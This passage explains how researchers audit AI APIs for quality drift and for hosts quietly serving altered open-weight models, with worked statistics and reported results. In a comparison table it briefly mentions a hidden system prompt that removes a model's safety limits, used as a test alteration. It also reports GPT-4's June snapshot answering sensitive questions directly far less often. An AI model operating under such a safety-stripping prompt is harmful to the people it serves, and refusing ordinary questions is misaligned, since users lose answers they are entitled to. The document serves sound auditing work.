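All these audits treat the recorded label as correct. That is usually safe for a spoken digit, but people can disagree about the emotion on a face, and Chen and colleagues warn that such labels are subjective and noisy. When preparing the Yelp data, they counted three-star reviews as positive, so a service that called one negative was marked wrong. They also had to match the companies' labels by hand, for instance by treating "happy" and "happiness" as the same.

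If a share e of the labels in a two-label test is wrong at random, the measured change in accuracy is (1 − 2e) times the true change. With 10% wrong labels, a real gain of 2 points appears as 1.6. Random errors shrink a change but do not create one, because the auditor uses the same labels on both dates. Errors that follow a pattern are worse because they can make an improvement look like a decline. If annotators regularly mistook sarcastic complaints for praise, a service that learned to recognise sarcasm would appear to become less accurate.

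The scoring rule can mislead in a similar way. For images with several objects, the score is the number of tags that the service and the annotators share, divided by the number of different tags that either used. If a photograph contains a person, a ball and a racket, a service scores 1 if it returns all three tags. If an update makes the service drop the racket tag because its confidence in that tag is low, the score falls to 2/3, even if the model recognises rackets as well as before. Chen and colleagues think something like this probably happened at Everypixel, whose confidence rose on every set while its accuracy fell.

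A company can also train on public test sets, deliberately or by collecting data from the web, and its service would then do better on the test than on customers' data. Chen and colleagues doubt that this happened because many of the sets' licences forbid commercial use, most of the services scored below the 90% or more that they consider typical of overfitting, and several scores fell over time. These reasons don't rule it out. A crawler can collect data whatever its licence, several speech services did score above 95%, and scores could fall because a company dropped old training data in an update.

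The same doubt applies to the face services' improvement in 2018. The researchers had not released their portraits, but the paper named the six parliaments they came from, and the photographs were on public websites. A company could have collected them and tuned its model to this test. Testing the services on new faces with the same balance of gender and skin type would have shown whether the improvement extended beyond the original portraits.

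Even a test set that no provider has seen may differ from what customers send. The speech recordings in HAPI have almost no background noise, and few of its face images show more than one person. A company that wants to transcribe calls from a busy street would have to test the services on some of its own recordings, which it would need to label first.

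## The dispute over whether GPT-4 got worse, and later quality complaints

By July 2023 many users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT believed that GPT-4, the model behind it, had got worse since its release. Some repeated a rumour that OpenAI had lowered the quality to save on computing, which OpenAI denied. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, then reported large changes between two versions of the model. They sent the same items to both versions and compared the scores, much as the HAPI project had done with classification services. But a language model returns free text, so they also had to decide what counted as a correct answer. Critics objected to this scoring and to the choice of test items.

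### What changed between March and June 2023

OpenAI offered customers two fixed snapshots each of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, dated March and June 2023. Chen and colleagues queried all four at a temperature of 0.1. These are GPT-4's results on five of the eight tasks in the revised paper:

| Task | Items | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
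| Count the "happy" numbers in a short interval | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Write code that runs exactly as returned | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Give a direct answer to a sensitive question | 100 | 21% | 5% |
| Give an opinion in a survey | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.)

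Other scores rose between March and June. When GPT-4 worked inside a program that searches Wikipedia, it matched the correct answers 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June, partly because the March version did not follow the format the program expected. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the prime-number questions also rose, from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to write "No" first and then reason to the right conclusion, but the scoring counted only the "No".

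Randomness cannot explain differences this large. Chen and colleagues ran the opinion survey twice on each version of GPT-3.5, and 2.8% of answers changed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% changed.

### The prime-number test

The prime-number test in the first version of the paper contained only primes. GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of the 500 numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could get either score without doing any mathematics. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers with no prime factor below 30. The March version almost always guessed prime, and the June version almost always guessed composite.

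A model that answers "prime" to everything would score 100% on a test of 500 primes. If an update made it answer "composite" to everything, its score would fall to 0%, even though it could not tell primes from composites before or after the update. If the test also included 500 composites, the model would score 50% both times.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in their revision, and the March version's score of 84.0% on this balanced test looks like evidence of real ability. But they drew the composites at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5. A model that looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers composite and all others prime, would also score about 84%:

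| Test set | Always "prime" | Always "composite" | Last digit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 500 composites with no factor below 30 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 50% | 50% | 84% |

The March score therefore fits both explanations. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's worked answers and found the logic mostly sound, with seven correct conclusions. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to the March version's answer on 19,997, which listed every prime that might be a factor and then concluded that none was, without showing any division. Harder composites distinguish the two explanations better, but they make up only about 5% of the composites in this range, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 27.

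The June version's 51.1% is easier to interpret because that version answered "composite" to about 99% of the questions. Its average reply had also shrunk from 638 characters to 4, although it was prompted to think step by step.

### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that the paper measured behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), but readers took it to measure capability (what the model can do with a suitable prompt). A model acquires most of its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and which developers do not repeat for the same model. Developers regularly fine-tune a model after that, which is cheaper and mostly changes which capabilities it displays. A large change in behaviour between March and June is therefore expected, but a large loss of capability is not.

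The happy-number task supports this reading. When Chen and colleagues left out the request to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. With the request, the March version scored 83.6% and the June version 35.2%. The June version was no worse without the request, but it had stopped writing out the steps that made the March version accurate. Showing that it could still do the calculation would require a prompt that made it write the steps again.

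The code test also penalised a change in format. The June version put Markdown code markers around its programs. These markers format code neatly in a chat window, but the program won't run if software submits the whole reply. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, GPT-4 solved 52% of the problems in March and 70% in June. Fifty problems are too few to be confident that it improved, but the results don't suggest that it had got worse at programming.

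Formatting changes still matter to a company whose software submits the whole reply. When told to answer yes or no in square brackets, the March version of GPT-4 complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version often failed because it capitalised the word. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such drift breaks products built on the API, and that knowing a different prompt would work is little help to users.

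The study therefore shows that two named versions of GPT-4 behaved very differently on identical prompts. It does not show a general decline. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it is very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall. The study is also not evidence for the rumour about saving money, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers were not suggesting this. They also did not catch OpenAI changing a model while keeping its name the same, since the two snapshots had different dates and customers could choose between them.

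### Three bugs behind the complaints about Claude in 2025

In August 2025 users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. This time the company investigated and published the causes, in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). Three separate faults had overlapped:

| Fault | Main period | What users could see | What Anthropic's records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to mid-September | Worse answers, often throughout a conversation | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
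| A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | The setting came from an attempt to speed up text generation |
| A compiler bug in the code that selects tokens | 25 August to 12 September | Worse answers, mainly from Haiku 3.5 | An earlier workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024 |

Users noticed that something was wrong, but their reports conflicted because most requests were still fine. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. After one misrouted request, a user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had far more trouble than average.

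Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The degradation would have been hard to measure anyway because only a small share of requests was affected. If a misrouted request had a 60% chance of a correct answer instead of 80%, and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting that fall with 80% power would take nearly a million queries in each of the two samples being compared. In the worst hour, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points, and detecting that would take about 2,600 queries per sample, all sent within that hour. Anthropic also releases changes to a small group of users first, but it said it had relied too much on noisy evaluations.

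Comparing platforms could have helped an outsider distinguish a serving fault from a change to the model itself. Google's cloud misrouted fewer than 0.0004% of its Sonnet 4 requests and had neither of the other two faults. If Claude had produced stray Thai characters on Anthropic's API but not on Google's cloud, a serving fault would have been the better explanation.

No outsider could have found the compiler bug from the answers. The TPU servers used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which returned completely wrong results at some batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could come or go depending on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. Diagnosis took time even with internal records, partly because Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. *Model output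 quality* (2025), the company's notice of 9 September, described two bugs, one of which affected both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Eight days later the company described three, and said that it had been unable to reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4.

Anthropic also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Its detailed account makes this more credible, since it explains the complaints without such a policy, but customers cannot check the account against the company's records. Some engineers criticised the proposed remedies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was surprised that Anthropic planned more evaluations but did not mention unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known result.

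### Later accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI

In spring 2026 users again complained about Claude Code, and this time the model servers were working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. It told users about the change, and reversed it on 7 April after they objected.
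- On 26 March it released an update that was meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. A bug deleted it again on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or less unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

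Testing the same models directly through the API would not have revealed the problem, because the API was unaffected. Anthropic's own evaluations did not reproduce the complaints at first, and two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from its staff. Users could also see that their usage allowances were running out faster than expected. Anthropic believes that the missing reasoning stopped its servers from reusing earlier work, so each request used up more of the allowance. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions, and quoted one who said the company had "gaslit" them before admitting the problem.

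OpenAI has published accounts of its own. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that, after complaints about OpenAI's programming tool Codex, the Codex team found several smaller faults and gradual shifts in behaviour, but no single large fault. In April 2026 a Google engineer noticed that Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names. According to *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI traced this behaviour to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers, and found it in every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

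### Fixed daily test sets

Independent trackers try to replace users' impressions with regular measurements. MarginLab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code itself, so its results also reflect the system prompt and surrounding software. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change in the success rate is statistically significant at the 5% level if it reaches 13.8 percentage points for one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 points for a week's 350 or 2.3 points for 1,400 tasks over four weeks.

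A drop as large as the threshold would be detected only about half the time. The success rate would have to fall by about 20 points to have an 80% chance of being detected in a single day. The word limit of April 2026 lasted four days. MarginLab's schedule would cover 200 tasks in that time, which would put the threshold at about 7 points, so a 3-point drop would most likely have gone unnoticed. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the daily test would also produce about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed.

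More tasks would help, but they cost money. DailyBench, another tracker, tested five models four times a day for $5 a day, and its developer stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Much cheaper monitoring is possible if the auditor only wants to know whether something has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests before comparing two periods. With a and b as a token's average log-probability in the first and second period, the test statistic is

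S = average of |a − b| over all the tokens seen

For example, if three tokens average −0.22, −1.90 and −3.10 in the first period and −0.25, −1.75 and −3.40 in the second, S is (0.03 + 0.15 + 0.30) / 3 = 0.16. To check whether this exceeds ordinary variation, the auditor pools the replies from both periods and repeatedly shuffles them into two random groups, recalculating S each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an S of 0.16 or more, the change is statistically significant at the 5% level.

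Chauvin and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on 290 slightly altered copies of five open-weight models. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The costs are for sampling each prompt once an hour at GPT-4.1's prices:

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
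|---|---|---|
| One token's log-probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| 25 prompts with 50-token answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but the costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was worse at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes to the parameters.

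Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and collected 1.7 million replies. Testing at every reply with a 5% threshold would have produced tens of thousands of false alarms, so they reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the live monitor was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. It flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them to open-weight models. The false-alarm rate is unknown because the providers confirmed none of these changes. Two providers did not reply to the researchers' questions, and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

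The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive. A provider could store its old answer to "x" and keep returning it after changing the model.

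### Monitoring without log-probabilities

For the other endpoints, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts on which the two leading tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model makes it pick one of them almost every time. If two tokens have equal scores, the model picks each half the time at any temperature. If an update raises one score by 0.05, that token's share rises only to 51% at temperature 1, but to 99% at temperature 0.01. The same update would have no visible effect on an ordinary prompt with one clear favourite.

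The auditor finds such prompts by sending random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get more than one answer. The search worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The auditor samples each chosen prompt 50 times as a baseline, then sends five of them three times each at every check. On a larger set of altered models, this reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the cheapest comparable method cost $67 and reached 0.88.

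A single check can easily mislead, because a prompt with two equally likely answers gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, they therefore counted a change only if the answers had stayed near the baseline for at least four days and then away from it for at least four more. They found eight changes, and Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

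### Finding the cause of a change

Neither method can tell a new model from new serving software. An auditor who gets an alarm can narrow down the cause with further comparisons:

| Possible cause | Disclosed example | Comparison to make |
|---|---|---|
| Different weights (the model's parameters) | Together AI's switch to a 14-billion-parameter model | Fingerprints of the old model and its likely successors |
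| System prompt or app | Claude Code's word limit | The same request through the app and directly through the API |
| Serving software | Anthropic's compiler bug | The same model on another cloud platform |
| Heavy load | None in these accounts | Busy and quiet hours over several weeks |

These comparisons can mislead when two causes overlap or one produces the symptoms of another. A system prompt added on the API itself would also affect direct requests, though the billed token count may reveal it. Altered system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents, and the third came from a faulty update.

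The effect of server load is especially hard to isolate. Batch sizes vary with traffic and can change a model's outputs, so a difference between day and night is not enough to show that a host switches to a cheaper model at busy times. Anthropic's routing bug became much worse after a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, and the timing of complaints could have wrongly suggested deliberate rationing.

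Monitoring detects changes from the model that was running when it began. If the host was already running a compressed copy, the service will appear stable, and only a comparison with a trusted reference copy can reveal the difference.

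## Testing whether a host serves the open-weight model it names

To check whether a host runs the open-weight model it names, an auditor can download the parameters and run a reference copy. Running the copy needs only computing time, so the auditor can draw thousands of answers to each prompt. The auditor can also read the exact probabilities the copy assigns, even if the host returns only text. A second copy can be compressed or retrained to measure how often a test detects the change.

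Choosing the reference takes some judgement. Many hosts run models with 16-bit numbers, so an auditor whose copy uses 32 bits has to decide whether a 16-bit endpoint counts as faithful. The largest models also need more hardware than most auditors own. Wu, Ying and colleagues note in *Ventor-QTest* (2026) that the official guide for Kimi K2, a large model from Moonshot AI, gives 16 graphics processors as the smallest installation for one common configuration. For such models, auditors may have to use the developer's own API as the reference, which can have settings that outsiders cannot see.

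### Model Equality Testing step by step

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed an equality test that needs only text from the host. The null hypothesis is that, for every prompt x in the auditor's set and every possible completion y,

P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

where P is the reference's output distribution and Q is the host's. In the main experiments, the auditor asks both sides to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, at temperature 1. Each side supplies an average of ten completions per prompt, up to 50 tokens long, which makes 250 in all.

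Counting how often each exact completion occurs would not work, because at this length hardly any completion occurs twice. The test therefore gives credit for partial matches. It uses a string kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two texts:

k(y, y′) = number of positions at which y and y′ have the same token

The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity within each set of completions with the similarity between the two sets:

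MMD = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the host set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

If the host runs the same model as the reference, its completions resemble the reference completions as much as those resemble each other, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets is close to zero. When the test uses several prompts, it compares only completions of the same prompt.

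Suppose the prompt is "She grew up in" and each side gives three completions:

| Reference | Host |
|---|---|
| a small town | the small town |
| a small city | the small town |
| a large town | the large town |

The three pairs of reference completions match in 2, 2 and 1 positions, an average of 1.67. The host's pairs match in 3, 2 and 2 positions, an average of 2.33. The nine pairs with one completion from each side match in 11 positions in total, an average of 1.22 per pair. The MMD is therefore 1.67 + 2.33 − 2 × 1.22 = 1.56.

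A permutation test, the same shuffling procedure as in log-probability tracking, shows whether this value is unusually large. The six completions can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. The true division gives the highest value and the next highest is 0.44, so the p-value is 10%. That is too high to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level, even though the host always writes "the" where the reference writes "a". With four completions per side, there would be 35 divisions and the lowest possible p-value would be 2.9%. With hundreds of completions, there are too many divisions to try, so auditors use 500 to 1,000 random shuffles.

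This kernel effectively compares how often each token appears at each position and ignores how tokens combine. If the reference returned "red apple" and "green pear" half the time each, and the host returned "red pear" and "green apple" half the time each, the MMD would be zero on average. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because kernels that can detect every difference need many more samples.

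The test had a median power of 77.4%, at an average of ten completions per prompt, on five models from Meta and Mistral with known alterations. The alterations were 4-bit and 8-bit quantization, 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise text from its own model). Power was much lower for 16-bit numbers. The test had more than 50% power to detect fine-tuning after only 42 training steps, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It detected a swap for a different model every time, except within Meta's Llama family. It distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version, which has almost nine times as many parameters, in 75% of trials.

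### The 2024 audit of 31 Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine hosts offered four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference at the 1% significance level in at least half of ten repeated tests. Eleven endpoints failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. None of the endpoints at Azure, Anyscale, DeepInfra or Together AI failed. The paper discloses that Liang, a coauthor, co-founded Together AI. The researchers did not share the results with any host before publication. The most expensive set of prompts cost $0.93 at the most expensive endpoint.

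The result depended partly on the prompts. For the two smaller models, the researchers also used programming problems and general instructions, and three of the eleven endpoints failed only on those. A pass therefore covers only the kinds of prompt in the test. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold closed models that used the same test, likewise warns that a pass does not certify faithful serving. A host could also treat requests it recognises as tests differently from ordinary ones, and no black-box test can fully rule this out.

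Some deviations were large. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. This does not show that Perplexity was running a different model, because the distance measures only how much the answers changed. Perplexity's completions were less varied than the reference's. In the three examples that Gao and colleagues print, Perplexity's continuation about a book gives the same publisher and year each time, while the reference varies them. A host running the correct weights could produce this pattern by using a lower temperature than requested.

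A large MMD also does not necessarily mean worse answers. Across pairs of endpoints and reference versions, it accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap on programming problems. Disclosure did not predict test results either. Only two hosts disclosed optimisations that could alter answers. Together AI, which mentioned quantization, passed every test, and Fireworks, which mentioned reusing stored answers for similar prompts, failed one.

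### Ranking one answer per prompt

An auditor gets more variety from one completion each of ten prompts than from ten completions of one prompt. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send the host 100 ordinary user prompts once each and draw 100 answers to each prompt from the reference copy. They then check where each of the host's answers falls among the reference answers to the same prompt.

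The test orders answers by a score called the log-rank. At every position, the auditor's reference copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least probable, and the test records the rank of the token in the answer. If an answer's four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 4 and 2, the natural logarithms are 0, 0, 1.39 and 0.69, and their average, 0.52, is the score. An answer consisting entirely of the reference copy's first choices scores zero, and more surprising answers score higher. The reference copy supplies the probabilities, so the host needs to return only text.

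The host's answer then gets a rank between 0 and 1:

r = (reference answers with a lower score + U × reference answers with the same score) / 100

U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 62 reference answers have lower scores, 4 have the same score and U is 0.5, the rank is 0.64. When the host runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the same distribution, so the ranks across many prompts spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the host's model makes choices that are unlikely under the reference model, the ranks cluster near 1.

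A Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks are from an even spread. With the n ranks in ascending order, r(1) to r(n), the statistic is

ω² = 1 / (12n) + sum over i of [(2i − 1) / (2n) − r(i)]²

With four prompts, perfectly even ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.10, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 are close to these and give a test statistic of 0.02. Ranks of 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 give 0.66, well above the 5% significance threshold of roughly 0.46.

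Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with the MMD test by sending a varying share of requests to an altered model. The figures below are each test's power, averaged over all shares from 0 to 100%:

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| 4-bit Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| 4-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| 8-bit Llama 3.2 3B | 0.132 | 0.158 |
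| 8-bit Mistral 7B | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| 8-bit Gemma 2 9B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden system prompt that removes safety limits (six cases) | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

Both tests wrongly reject about 5% of faithful endpoints by design, so an average near 0.05 means a test did no better than chance. The rank test averaged near 0.05 for two of the three 8-bit models. It had more power than the MMD test against full replacement by another model and against fine-tuning, which it could detect within the first pass through 500 training examples.

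Both tests sent the host 100 requests, but the rank test had the advantage of 10,000 reference answers. The MMD test had only 100 completions from the host, while Gao and colleagues normally used 250. The rank test is the better choice if reference answers are cheap and calls to the host are expensive. But for a model that needs 16 graphics processors, 10,000 reference answers may cost more than the extra calls.

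Zhu and colleagues also ran both tests many times on live endpoints. Each test rejected Llama 3.2 3B at Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials. For Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, the MMD test rejected the endpoint every time, but the rank test did so only 19% of the time. The MMD test's rate was so high because the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position and destroyed the matches that the kernel counts. After the researchers restored the space, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

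Some of the remaining rejections may have come from hardware. As a control, the researchers ran the same models on two types of Nvidia graphics processor, the A6000 and the A100. The MMD test rejected the faithful copy in 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test in 6% to 9%, although the expected rate for both was 5%. An auditor who assumes a 5% false-positive rate will therefore wrongly accuse somewhat more hosts than expected.

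### How much quantization changes a model

Both tests often detect 4-bit copies and struggle with 8-bit ones. One reason is that 8-bit copies behave much like the originals. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, scored five open-weight models on four benchmarks before and after converting them to an 8-bit number format. The scores are percentages:

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
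|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 62.3 | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 | 22.6 → 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 → 58.7 | 36.0 → 32.3 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 21.6 → 22.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 → 77.8 | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 | 29.6 → 33.2 |
| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 → 82.0 | 86.8 → 86.9 | 37.4 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 31.1 |

The smaller models lost a few points in mathematics, and the two largest hardly changed. The smaller models' losses are uncertain because some scores varied by several points between runs of the same model. Llama 3 8B's five-point drop on competition maths is the clearest exception. The smaller models' science scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so they carry little information.

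An auditor who relied on benchmarks would need about 850 independent questions per side to detect that five-point fall with 80% power. Detecting Llama 3 8B's half-point loss in general knowledge would take more than 170,000, though sending both sides the same questions would reduce the number. A customer might reasonably not care about a loss that small, but they are still not receiving the product they are paying for, and the benchmarks do not cover every task.

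Cai and colleagues found other text-based methods no better at detecting 8-bit copies. Classifiers they trained on 10,000 answers from each version distinguished the versions with 49% to 52% accuracy, no better than chance. Similar classifiers distinguish different models with about 98% accuracy. Asking models to identify themselves revealed at most their family and developer, and fewer than 5% of their answers about size or precision were right.

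Cai and colleagues also found the MMD test less powerful than Gao and colleagues had reported. On smaller models, its power to detect an 8-bit copy was below 20% and usually close to 5%. It did better on 70B models, but its power again fell to about 5% when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues' median power of 77.4% includes easier alterations, such as 4-bit copies and watermarks, which explains part of the gap. They also set the threshold by drawing fresh reference samples, which can give more power than the shuffling Cai and colleagues used. The rank test's results on 8-bit models support Cai and colleagues' lower figures, at least for small models and a few hundred queries.

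Quantization directly changes a model's output probabilities, so an auditor could try to detect it by comparing them. The first version of Cai and colleagues' *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* called this the strongest software method, but found that probabilities also varied between versions of the serving software and between types of graphics processor. The NeurIPS version concludes that randomness in production systems defeats methods based on probabilities. The log-probability monitor in the previous section avoids much of this problem by comparing an endpoint with its own past, which cancels any constant effect of hardware. Comparing a host's servers with an auditor's own copy of the model does not cancel that effect. Cai and colleagues therefore recommend that hosts use secure hardware to prove which model they ran.

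### Rejections caused by a system prompt

To measure how often an inserted system prompt makes a text test reject an honest host, Wang and colleagues took five small models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, left them unchanged, and added one of three system prompts. One was a single space, one was the sentence "You are a helpful assistant.", and one was about 50 tokens of instructions for customer service. They counted how many of the five models each test then rejected:

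| Test | Single space | Short sentence | Customer-service prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD test | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 of 15 (67%) |
| Rank test | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Tool choices (AgentProv) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 15 (7%) |

AgentProv compares models by the tools they choose rather than the wording of their answers. The auditor gives the model a task, such as sending an email, and offers several equivalent tools, such as Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. Models have stable preferences among these tools, probably acquired in training. The auditor repeats each of 20 tasks 50 times, with the tools in random order, and records how often the model chooses each one. If the reference model chooses the three email tools 80%, 15% and 5% of the time and the host's model chooses them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time, the squared differences add up to 0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0025 = 0.285. A permutation test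 then checks whether the combined difference across all 20 tasks is larger than chance would produce.

The percentages in the table come from very few trials. With one rejection in 15, the true rate could be from under 1% to about 32%, and with ten rejections it could be from 38% to 88%. The trials also reuse the same five models, so they are not fully independent. The advantage over the MMD test is still large enough to be convincing for models of this size, but larger models may react less to a stray space.

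Whether these rejections are errors depends on what the auditor meant to test. A system prompt changes the output distribution, so the MMD and rank tests correctly rejected their null hypothesis. The rejections are false positives only if the auditor treats them as evidence of a different model, as Wang and colleagues do in this experiment. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) defines a false positive more narrowly, as the rejection of an endpoint that runs the claimed model in the same configuration as the reference. By that definition, rejecting a host that adds a system prompt is not an error. A rejection therefore establishes that the endpoint differs from the reference, the second of the five levels of claim, but does not identify the model or the cause of the difference.

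Hosts often change the prompt. Wang and colleagues compared billed token counts with the official prompt format on 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% deviated from it. They then ran all three tests on nine endpoints. The MMD test rejected eight, the rank test seven, and AgentProv two. One of the two that AgentProv rejected, offering Llama 3.2 3B, billed for 25 tokens that the auditor had not sent. The other, offering Mistral Nemo, failed every test but showed no sign of an inserted prompt, so it is the best candidate for an altered model. The hosts have not confirmed what they ran, so nobody knows which test was right most often.

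AgentProv ignores small changes in wording, so it may also miss moderate quantization. The rank test rejected an endpoint for Llama 3.1 8B that AgentProv did not reject, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a difference in precision may be the reason. AgentProv is enough for a customer who only wants to know whether the host swapped the model, but a customer who needs the exact published behaviour, for instance to reproduce an experiment, needs a text test and has to investigate each rejection.

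### Moonshot's tests of Kimi hosts

Developers of open-weight models have begun to audit hosts themselves. Moonshot started after users complained about how Kimi K2 called tools at other companies' endpoints. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those of the official API. It measures whether the host's model calls a tool in the same cases:

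F1 = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (host's tool calls + official tool calls)

It also measures schema accuracy, the share of the host's tool calls that have the required format. These are some of the results of 15 November 2025 for the version Kimi K2 0905:

| Host or software | Tool calls | F1 | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's official API | 1,274 | Reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 80% or more | 100% |
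| vLLM | 1,325 | 80% or more | 76.0% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 80% or more | 73.1% |
| Together AI | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

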